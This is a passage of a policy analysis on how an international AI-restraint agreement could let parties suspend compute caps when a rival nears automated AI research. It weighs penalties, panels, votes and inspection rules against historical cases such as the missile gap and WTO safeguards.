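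Drafters could instead penalize every claim, true or false. The penalty would have to fall within a narrower range, between about 0.22 and 1.09, but nobody would have to establish afterwards whether the rival had a breakthrough. OpenAI's competitor clause already includes a small penalty like this, since the company must publicly acknowledge using the clause.

Neither kind of payment removes the unilateralist's curse. If each of the seven parties can release all the others from the agreement, and each does so after one positive signal, the false-alarm rate is still 79%. A penalty between 1.58 and about 6.9 would make a party wait for a second positive signal. That might be sensible if the parties can compare evidence before anyone makes a claim, but it silences a party that has the only warning.

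### Why the others should discount an interested claim

Taking the final decision away from the invoking party helps only if the others can learn something from what it tells them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what economists call cheap talk, in which an informed sender gives a receiver a message that does not directly affect either side's payoff, and the receiver then acts on it. If their interests differ, the sender can credibly report only which broad range the truth lies in.

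A version of their model shows why. Suppose the invoking party knows how advanced a rival is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The other parties want to raise the cap to match the rival, while the invoking party always wants the cap 0.1 higher than that. If the others took its reports literally, the invoking party would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. The others would learn to subtract 0.1, and the invoking party would then exaggerate by more.

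In equilibrium, the invoking party can credibly say only whether the rival is below or above 0.3. The others then set the cap at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 if the rival is below and 0.65 if it is above. If the rival is at exactly 0.3, the invoking party wants a cap of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie on either side of that point. If it wanted the cap 0.25 or more above what the others wanted, they could learn nothing from its messages.

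According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, full disclosure is possible when sender and receiver want the same thing, but messages are worthless at the other extreme, where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

In the seven-party example, a claim from a party that would invoke the exception whatever it knew leaves the probability of a breakthrough at 10%. If the same party has looked at its evidence and faces a penalty between the two limits, its claim raises the probability to 31%. A suitable penalty is therefore useful even when a vote or an independent panel makes the decision.

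### Why an escape should be costly but usable

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that repeatedly choose whether to keep a trade agreement. In some years, domestic industries press unusually hard for protection. A government can keep the agreement, break it, or use an escape clause, which requires it to accept a penalty and lets it return to the agreement the following year.

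A government keeps its promise when it would gain less from breaking it than it would pay to escape. When the gain is larger, it pays and escapes, as long as the price is below K, Rosendorff and Milner's term for the price at which a government is indifferent between paying to escape and leaving for good. If the price is too low, governments escape constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it exceeds K, the agreement collapses as soon as the pressure is strong enough. No outside enforcer has to collect the payment, because a government pays voluntarily to preserve its reputation. An institution only has to tell the other governments that the payment was made.

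K falls when a government cares less about future cooperation. This is a problem for an AI agreement because a party that believes a rival is about to automate AI research may not expect the agreement to last long. A price that works in ordinary years could then cause that party to leave the agreement.

Arms treaties rarely allow a temporary escape. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because arms control faces fewer sudden domestic pressures than trade, since few interest groups besides the military are closely involved. An AI agreement would be more like trade in this respect, because it would limit large companies with money to spend on lobbying. The 1936 naval treaty, which Rosendorff and Milner do not discuss, is an example of an arms treaty that did include an escape clause.

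Governments often know more about the pressure on them than anyone else can verify. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, show that a free escape clause is then worthless, because every government will always claim that the pressure is high enough. They examine three ways to make escape costly:

- The government must actually charge the higher tariff it asked for, even if a lower one would suit it better.
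- It must pay its trading partner.
- It must wait before it can escape again.

Under some assumptions, including that governments are patient, each of these can make an escape clause worth having.

### What trade safeguards charge

The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* lets a country restrict imports temporarily when they surge and seriously injure a domestic industry. The exporters need not have done anything wrong, so a safeguard resembles a breakthrough exception more closely than a penalty for cheating does. The country must first hold an investigation and publish its reasons. It then faces several costs:

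- **Compensation.** It must try to offer the affected exporters equally valuable trade concessions. If they can't agree within 30 days, the exporters may withdraw concessions of their own. They have to wait three years to do so if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.
- **Time limits.** A safeguard lasts up to four years, or eight with an extension. If it is due to last more than a year, the country must loosen it at regular intervals.
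- **A waiting period.** The country can't restrict the same product again for as long as the last safeguard lasted, with a minimum of two years. There is an exception for measures of 180 days or less.

In a trade emergency, a country can act on preliminary evidence for up to 200 days. It should do so by raising tariffs, and it must refund the extra duties if the full investigation finds no injury. Nobody can refund a training run, but an AI agreement could require a party that exceeded its limits because of a false alarm to train correspondingly less afterwards.

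Governments used safeguards much less than the drafters might have expected. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, counts 150 safeguard cases that led to protection between 1947 and 1994. Only 18 of these came from 1987 to 1994, compared with more than 700 antidumping measures, which are duties on goods that foreign firms allegedly sell at unfairly low prices. Antidumping duties require no compensation, and a government that loses a dispute over one can often settle by cancelling the duty and refunding the money.

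The WTO's founding agreements reduced the penalty for using safeguards in 1995 by introducing the three-year delay on retaliation. Safeguard use rose from about two a year to about four, but governments imposed 333 antidumping measures between 1995 and 1997. These figures fit Rosendorff and Milner's theory that governments choose the escape with the smallest penalty, but they don't prove it, because safeguards also required stronger evidence of injury than antidumping measures did.

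Safeguards have recently become more popular. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) counts 14 new investigations in 2025 and 21 by June 2026, on course to pass the record of 34 set in 2002. But governments still look for ways around the limits. The European Union's steel safeguard expired in mid-2026 after eight years, and the EU then changed its steel tariff commitments. The WTO (2026) reports that Japan thought the change was meant to keep equivalent restrictions in place. The EU replied that its new measure was not a safeguard.

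Parties to an AI agreement would also have ways to escape its limits without invoking the breakthrough exception. A company might split one large training run into several smaller ones or label the run safety research, and a state might withdraw by citing its "supreme interests". Drafters who make the exception harder to invoke should therefore check that none of these routes is easier.

### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

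In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched the first satellite. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets might soon have hundreds of missiles that could reach the United States.

| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles | Date to which it refers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint intelligence estimate, December 1957 | 500 possible | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
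| CIA, early 1960 | 36 | End of 1960 |
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | September 1961 |
| Actual number deployed | 2 | End of 1960 |

The joint estimates come from an internal review by the CIA (1970), which adds that even the September 1961 figure was somewhat high. The other numbers are from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The United States had at least as many deployed intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union throughout these years.

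Much of the error was honest. The agencies had good evidence that the missile worked but very little about how many the Soviet Union was building. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed them. They reasoned that a lack of evidence didn't mean a lack of missiles, which was sensible up to a point, since they couldn't observe most of the country. British analysts made more accurate estimates from very similar raw intelligence, so the American error came at least partly from the agencies' assumptions.

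Interests predictably influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which stood to receive more American missiles, often dissented from the joint estimates because it thought them too low, while the Army often thought them too high. John F. Kennedy used the higher figures in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Arms Control Association notes that the government often hired technical experts from firms that might win the resulting contracts, but it avoids accusing the Air Force or the Democrats of bad faith.

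The Soviet Union exaggerated too. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. An AI company seeking investors or a government seeking respect could have the same reason to overstate its progress, so even a rival's own announcement may be weak evidence of a breakthrough.

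The language of the estimates made matters worse. Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress figures for what the Soviet Union could theoretically build, which people compared with what the United States planned to build. An AI agreement can avoid this mistake by requiring the invoking party to state both what the rival could conceivably achieve and what it probably will achieve.

The error took four years to correct. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, satellite photographs began to narrow the uncertainty in August 1960, but conclusive proof came only in late 1961. Kennedy was president by then, so a penalty for false alarms would have come too late to affect the election. It would also have been hard to decide whether to penalize the Air Force, the CIA or Kennedy.

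### Who claims that China is racing

Many American claims about an AI race with China come from people who would benefit from looser rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has opposed some regulations, including copyright rules, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar arguments in both American parties. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to out-innovate China rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

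*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an analysis that calls the US–China race in significant respects a fiction. According to the analysis, the people promoting stronger versions of the race claim are almost exclusively in the West, and many prominent promoters benefit through investment, looser regulation or influence. It holds that the actual race is mainly between American companies.

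An interested party can still be right. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also quotes a 2018 instruction from China's leadership to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, as closing the gap. Neither fact settles the argument, because a country can be close behind without trying to build superintelligence first. Some people who doubt the race also argue for restraint, and a decider should allow for their interest too. It helps to ask whether the person making any of these claims would have reported the opposite if the evidence had pointed the other way.

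A false alarm can also become true because people act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. If the United States suspended its restraint over a false report and China responded by speeding up, a reviewer two years later might conclude that the report had been right. Reviewers therefore have to establish what the rival was doing on the day of the claim.

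### Why a party might keep a true warning to itself

A party may stay silent to protect the source of its information. In January 1917, British codebreakers intercepted a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain badly wanted the Americans to know, but revealing the telegram would have shown Germany that Britain could read its codes and shown the United States that Britain was intercepting traffic on American diplomatic cables. Britain waited more than a month, until it had a second copy from Mexico City that it could use to conceal how it had first obtained the telegram.

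Penalties make this problem worse. In the example, a party with one positive signal would accept a loss of up to about 1.09 from exposing its source if false alarms carried no penalty. With a penalty of 0.8 and a 69% chance that its warning is wrong, it would accept a loss of only about 0.54. If most evidence is likely to come from informants, drafters should choose a penalty near the bottom of the workable range.

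When several parties have the same warning, each may also wait for another to take the risk of reporting it. Then nobody might report it, even though most of them believe it.

A party could also respond to a breakthrough by secretly breaking the cap. It would get its larger model without alerting the rival, freeing its competitors, or risking the penalty for a false alarm. Suppose open and secret training are otherwise equally valuable, and the false-alarm penalty is 0.8. After one positive signal, an open claim still has a 0.69 chance of being false, so its expected penalty is 0.69 × 0.8, or about 0.55. To make the open claim the better choice, the punishment for cheating must exceed 5.5 if inspectors catch one secret run in ten, but only 1.1 if they catch half. An agreement with weak inspections therefore has to keep its false-alarm penalty small.

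### Comparing the remedies

Most ways of reducing one error make the other more likely.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence under seal | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
| Opening the invoking party's laboratories | False alarms | Missed emergencies |
| Releasing only the invoking party | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
| Releasing all parties | False alarms | Missed emergencies |
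| A limit on repeat claims | False alarms | Missed emergencies |
| Review and a penalty | False alarms | Missed emergencies |

**Evidence under seal** lets a party show its sources to a few people whom all seven trust. The WTO's safeguard rules similarly let firms submit confidential evidence, though the authorities may ask them for a public summary or an explanation of why they can't provide one. The risk is that nobody outside the small group can challenge the evidence. Before the Iraq war, German intelligence kept American analysts from freely questioning Curveball, the informant behind the false laboratory claim.

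Sealing evidence works best when a party can withhold it but not fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this kind of evidence from cheap talk. Original satellite images and records of chip purchases come close to that standard. An informant's story does not, and restricting it to five people doesn't make it more reliable.

**Opening the invoking party's laboratories** penalizes every claim, because the party risks revealing its trade secrets. Inspection would also help expose an invoking party that was itself breaking out. If opening its laboratories imposes a loss of 0.5 on the party, which is within the workable range of 0.22 to 1.09, the party will invoke only on a positive signal. But the loss will be greatest for the most advanced developers, which may also best understand what a rival can do. Having inspectors report only to an independent body would reduce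 that loss.

**Who is released** affects how much the invoking party gains. If the suspension frees all seven developers, the other six can use it too. Suppose this halves the invoking party's gain to 0.4. It then loses 0.6 from a false alarm, and its threshold for invoking is 0.6/4.6, or about 13%. That is above the 10% starting probability, so the party no longer invokes without evidence, even if there is no penalty. But each remaining false alarm frees seven developers, and a party with a true warning may prefer to train in secret and keep the whole advantage. Releasing only the invoking party makes an open claim more attractive, whether or not the claim is true.

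**A limit on repeat claims** makes a party consider whether it might need the exception later. Suppose a party that makes a false claim now can't use the exception in one later case with the usual 10% probability. Without the exception, it would lose 0.4 on average in the later case. With the exception and one signal to guide it, it would lose 0.116. Losing the exception therefore leaves it about 0.28 worse off, just enough to deter a claim without evidence, which would gain it 0.22.

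Unlike a fine, barring a party from making claims is a loss to the whole group, because a breakthrough may occur while that party is barred. If each claim frees every party from the agreement, the parties could also get around the limit by taking turns making claims. Applying the limit to all claims about the same rival would stop that, but it would also block a party that had found new evidence. An exception for evidence that no earlier claim had used would reduce that risk.

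Reviewing claims afterwards makes a penalty possible, but if reviewers check only whether the rival had a breakthrough, they will mostly punish honest parties. After one positive signal, 69% of claims turn out to be false even though the party was right to make them. It would be fairer to penalise a party only if its evidence at the time did not justify the claim. An honest party that trusted the reviewers could then make a claim without fearing a penalty for an unlucky outcome. Each party would have to deposit its evidence under seal when it made a claim, so that it could not improve its case later.

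The penalty could be hard to collect, particularly from a company that expects its new model to put it far ahead of its rivals. A deposit paid before the suspension starts would solve part of that problem, as long as small companies could afford it.

These burdens add up. Suppose a party that makes a claim loses 0.5 by having to open its laboratories, faces an expected penalty of 0.55, and gives up a later claim worth 0.28. Each burden may be reasonable alone, but together they total 1.33. An open claim is worth only 1.09 to a party with one good warning, so that party will say nothing.

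## A sample clause tested on five cases

The clause below combines a panel's finding, a vote and an expiry date. It is an illustration, not a recommendation from any treaty, company or researcher. It assumes that a panel can judge an AI breakthrough within days, which may be unrealistic because the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for do not yet exist.

1. **Day 0.** Any party may claim that another party has made a breakthrough in automating AI research, or probably will within six months. It gives a technical panel all its relevant evidence under seal.
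2. **By day 10.** The panel reports that the breakthrough is "likely" or "unlikely", or that it "cannot tell".
3. **By day 15.** The six parties other than the rival vote. If the panel reported "likely", a suspension starts unless five of them vote to stop it. After any other report, it starts only if five of them approve.
4. **The suspension.** For 60 days, the six may train models with up to twice the computing power that the cap allows. The suspension then ends unless four of them vote to renew it.
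5. **Review.** An auditor examines every claim, including those that failed. If there was no breakthrough, inspectors take custody of any model trained above the cap. The invoking party pays a penalty only if the evidence it filed did not justify the claim.

The rival is a party to the agreement in all five cases. If it were an outsider, all seven parties would vote and the panel would have no right to enter its laboratories, so the drafters would need different numbers.

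The closest real model is the surprise inspection in *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention. After an inspection, the convention's Executive Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should pay part of the cost. Unlike the convention, the sample clause lets the invoking party vote. This arguably counts that party's evidence twice, because the panel has already used it.

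If three of the six stay away, neither side can reach five votes. A suspension then starts if the panel reported "likely", and otherwise the cap stays.

Waiting 15 days does little harm compared with a wrong decision. On METR's trend, the length of task a rival's AI can complete grows by about 10% in that time, or 21% if the rival moves twice as fast. The harder problem is finishing an investigation in ten days. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei calls "the key step for *verifiability*" of any pacing commitment, would help because they would already know the rival's systems when the claim arrived.

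### A real breakthrough with good evidence

On day 0 the invoking party files original records of the rival's experiments from two unconnected sources. The records show AI systems doing most of the rival's research while its training runs stay below the cap. The panel inspects the rival's laboratory, confirms the records and reports "likely" on day 10. On day 15 one ally of the rival votes to block the suspension, but the other five parties do not, so the suspension begins.

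If each party could judge for itself, the invoking party would have been free 15 days earlier. If the six had to be unanimous, the ally's vote would have kept the cap in place. Honest voters would often have kept it in place by mistake, because if each voter's evidence is right 80% of the time, all six would see signs of a real breakthrough only 26% of the time.

The weak point is the 60-day suspension, which is useful only to a party that already has spare chips and a training run ready to start. The rival will still have its breakthrough on day 75, when three parties could end the suspension by refusing to renew it. Letting parties prepare from day 0 would make the 60 days more useful, but it would also make it easier to breach the agreement later.

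### A rumour based on a benchmark score

A leaked screenshot shows that the rival's unreleased model solved nearly every problem in a public set of research tasks. On day 0 the invoking party files the screenshot. On day 4 the rival lets the panel try the model on new tasks of similar difficulty, and it does much worse. The panel finds that the training data included the public tasks and reports "unlikely" on day 10. Two parties vote for a suspension on day 15, but the cap stays.

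A party judging for itself would have suspended restraint on day 0 over a contaminated test. Unanimity would have produced the right result here.

The vote could have gone wrong, though, because all six parties had seen the same score. If each had treated the score as independent evidence and ignored the panel, all six would have approved the suspension. Six independent positive signals would outweigh an "unlikely" from a panel that is right 90% of the time, and put the probability of a breakthrough at 98%. But the parties all had copies of one screenshot, which count as a single signal and leave the probability under 5%. The clause should therefore let parties override "unlikely" only on evidence that the panel has not examined. The drawback is that a party with such evidence would have to show it to the others.

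Asking the rival about the score before filing might have avoided the claim. The Chemical Weapons Convention urges its members to clear up doubts this way and gives the state being asked 10 days to answer. It doesn't require members to ask before requesting an inspection, which is sensible because a state that is cheating could use those days to hide the evidence.

Writing a benchmark score into the clause as an automatic trigger would be a mistake. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI development to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing restraint, whatever its purpose, and a score on a public test is easy to raise.

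### A breakthrough known only from a secret source

An engineer in the rival's laboratory tells the invoking party that AI systems now run most of the research there. The engineer is right, but only a few people know. On day 0 the invoking party files a summary without the engineer's name. On day 3 the panel asks to question the engineer, and the invoking party refuses. It also asks the panel not to inspect the engineer's team, since a sudden visit would show the rival where to look for the leak. On day 10 the panel reports that it cannot tell whether the claim is true. Two allies that trust the invoking party vote with it, the other three vote against, and the cap stays.

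In this case the sample clause missed an emergency. Counting the engineer's report as one positive signal gives a probability of 31%, above the 20% threshold. A party judging for itself would have acted correctly on day 0, but a unanimity rule would have failed in the same way as the clause.

The three parties that voted against had a reason to be wary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* recounts that in the negotiations on the nuclear test ban treaty, some states argued that information from national surveillance should not justify an inspection request, because they believed states with more surveillance would use it in a discriminatory way. The treaty still recognises national surveillance as a means of checking compliance. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would probably supply most of the secret evidence, and smaller members would have to decide how far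 to trust it.

### A rival that refuses the panel access

On day 0 the invoking party files evidence that amounts to one positive signal. On day 2 the panel asks to examine the rival's systems, and on day 4 the rival refuses, citing trade secrets. On day 10 the panel reports that it cannot tell whether the rival has made a breakthrough. On day 15 four parties vote for a suspension, one fewer than required, so the cap stays even if the rival is hiding a breakthrough.

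The rival's objection may be honest. Drawing on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's arms control research, Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that access that reassures one state can expose another's vulnerabilities. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept rather than expert findings. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

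Even so, the sample clause rewards refusing the panel access. Suppose a panel with access always reaches a finding and is right 90% of the time, while a panel without access can never tell whether a breakthrough occurred. Suppose also that each of the six parties votes on its own evidence.

| What the rival does | Chance that the cap stays if there is a breakthrough | Chance of a suspension if there is none |
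|---|---|---|
| Admits the panel | 4% | 3.6% |
| Refuses | 34% | 0.2% |

A rival that wants the cap to stay does better by refusing in both situations. If every rival reasons this way, the panel will never see inside a laboratory, and it won't be able to tell from a refusal whether a rival has made a breakthrough.

### A claim by the party in the lead

The leading party is about seven months ahead, the lead that Finke assumes the United States has over China. On day 0 it reports that the second-placed party has stolen its training methods and will soon overtake it. The panel finds traces of a break-in and reports "likely" on day 10. Four parties vote to stop the suspension because the leader still has far more chips than anyone else. The leader and one ally vote to let it start, and it does. All six may now double their training runs, but only the leader has enough idle chips to take full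 advantage, and by day 75 its lead has grown.

Parrack (2026) gives the claim some support in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warning that China could make up much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing models or copying research secrets. But Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. A leader with that advantage can wait for better evidence because it could speed up quickly once released from the agreement.

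Waiting therefore raises the threshold: if a missed emergency would do only 0.5 units of harm instead of 4, suspension needs a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. A finding of "likely" from a panel that is right 90% of the time raises the probability from 10% to only 50%, so this suspension is a false alarm even if the panel did its work well. Self-judgement would have freed the leader from the cap on day 0, with no end date, while a unanimity rule would have kept the cap in place.

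Other parties would probably distrust the leader whatever evidence it offered. In September, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the former Trump official David Sacks had challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their call for restraint was "just another bid for regulatory capture". *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, attributed the same call to the companies' wish to keep their market dominance. Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. If a company accused of seeking restraint for profit later asked to be released from it, critics in both countries could readily attribute that request to profit too.

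Berkowitz quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. By that reasoning, such a dispute would centre on the leader's measurements. The leader usually knows best how large its lead is, and has an interest in making it look small.

### The three rules side by side

| Case | Sample clause | Self-judgement | Unanimity of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
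| Real breakthrough, good evidence | Suspension on day 15 | Suspension on day 0 | Missed emergency |
| Benchmark rumour | Cap stays | False alarm | Cap stays |
| Secret source | Missed emergency | Suspension on day 0 | Missed emergency |
| Access refused | Cap stays; missed emergency if the breakthrough is real | Suspension on day 0; false alarm if there is no breakthrough | Cap stays; missed emergency if the breakthrough is real |
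| Claim by the leader | False alarm, for 60 days | False alarm, with no end date | Cap stays |

Counting successes would be misleading because the cases are not equally common. On the usual assumptions, nine in ten claims are false, so a rule that always suspends restraint looks much better in this table than it would in practice.

Suppose the panel cannot judge half the claims and judges 90% of the rest correctly. With honest voters, the loss over the usual 1,000 claims is 93 under the sample clause, 295 under unanimity, and 664 if any one of the six can release all of them on its own positive signal.

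### Repairing the clause

The easiest improvement is to require fewer votes. Under the sample clause, the cap stays after "cannot tell" even if the vote is four to two for suspension, which puts the probability of a breakthrough at 64%. After "likely", the suspension goes ahead even if the vote is four to two against it, which puts the probability at 6%. Requiring only four votes in both situations, but still five to override "unlikely", would reduce the total loss from 93 to 42. It would also have reversed the outcome in two of the cases, by suspending the cap when the rival refused access and by stopping the leader. However, a bloc of four could then protect a rival from a well-founded claim, whereas the original clause requires five.

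Four votes would not have helped the party with the secret source, which had only three. That party needs the panel to report a probability, with 20% or more counting as "likely". The engineer's report, at 31%, would then have been enough to start a suspension, because only three parties opposed it. But rumours that the panel could not disprove in ten days would also be accepted more easily, so this fix makes the benchmark case harder.

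**Refusal** of access needs its own rule. Even with the lower vote requirements, a rival hiding a breakthrough can double its chance of keeping the cap in place, from 5% to 10%, by refusing access. If the agreement treated refusal as a "likely" finding, a rival that refused would have only about a 2% chance of keeping the cap. A rival with nothing to hide would have a reason to allow access, because its risk of a mistaken suspension would be about 1% if it did and 10% if it refused.

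However, a party could make a claim mainly to gain access to a competitor's laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this risk by letting the inspected state protect confidential information unrelated to the convention and propose alternatives to full access. The inspectors must report how much access and cooperation they received. An AI panel could likewise accept a test on the rival's premises instead of a copy of the model. It could treat a refusal as "likely" only if the rival rejected every reasonable alternative.

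When the leader makes the claim, the panel should also have to decide whether the rival would overtake the leader if the cap stayed. Any suspension could then let a party train only until it matches the rival. A leader that was still ahead would gain nothing, while the parties behind it could catch up. But the leader would have to show the panel how capable its own systems were. And if the rival really had stolen the leader's methods and was using them recklessly, the leader would be the last party released, even though it was best able to respond.

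The leader might also refuse to sign. Daley argues that a state expecting its lead to last has little reason to accept even monitoring, while Salib expects China to reject permanent second place. So the parties may have to settle how much advantage a suspension can give anyone before they can agree on who may declare one.

After a false alarm, it would be hardest to take custody of the leader's models, because the leader could lose the most valuable model and might refuse to hand it over. Scher and colleagues mention placing key AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party left the agreement. The six could require any training above the cap to take place in a data centre in a third country. That would make custody more credible, but few governments would want their most advanced model kept abroad.

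### A checklist for any such clause

A breakthrough exception needs answers to six questions.

1. **Who may claim?** A party with one good source and little to gain should be able to afford a claim. Check whether a party can claim again on evidence that has already failed.
2. **Who finds the facts?** The panel needs access to the rival and enough time to use it. The agreement should state what probability counts as a positive finding.
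3. **Who authorises the suspension?** Work out the result if the rival's allies all vote together, if every party wants to train larger models, and if three parties stay away.
4. **What does silence mean?** Absent voters, an undecided panel and a rival that won't answer each need a separate rule. See whether anybody gains by staying silent.
5. **When does it expire?** The suspension should last long enough to finish a useful training run. Find out who can renew it and what happens to the models when it ends.
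6. **Who pays for error?** Separate honest mistakes from claims that the evidence never supported. Make sure that someone can collect the penalty from a party that has just become much more powerful.
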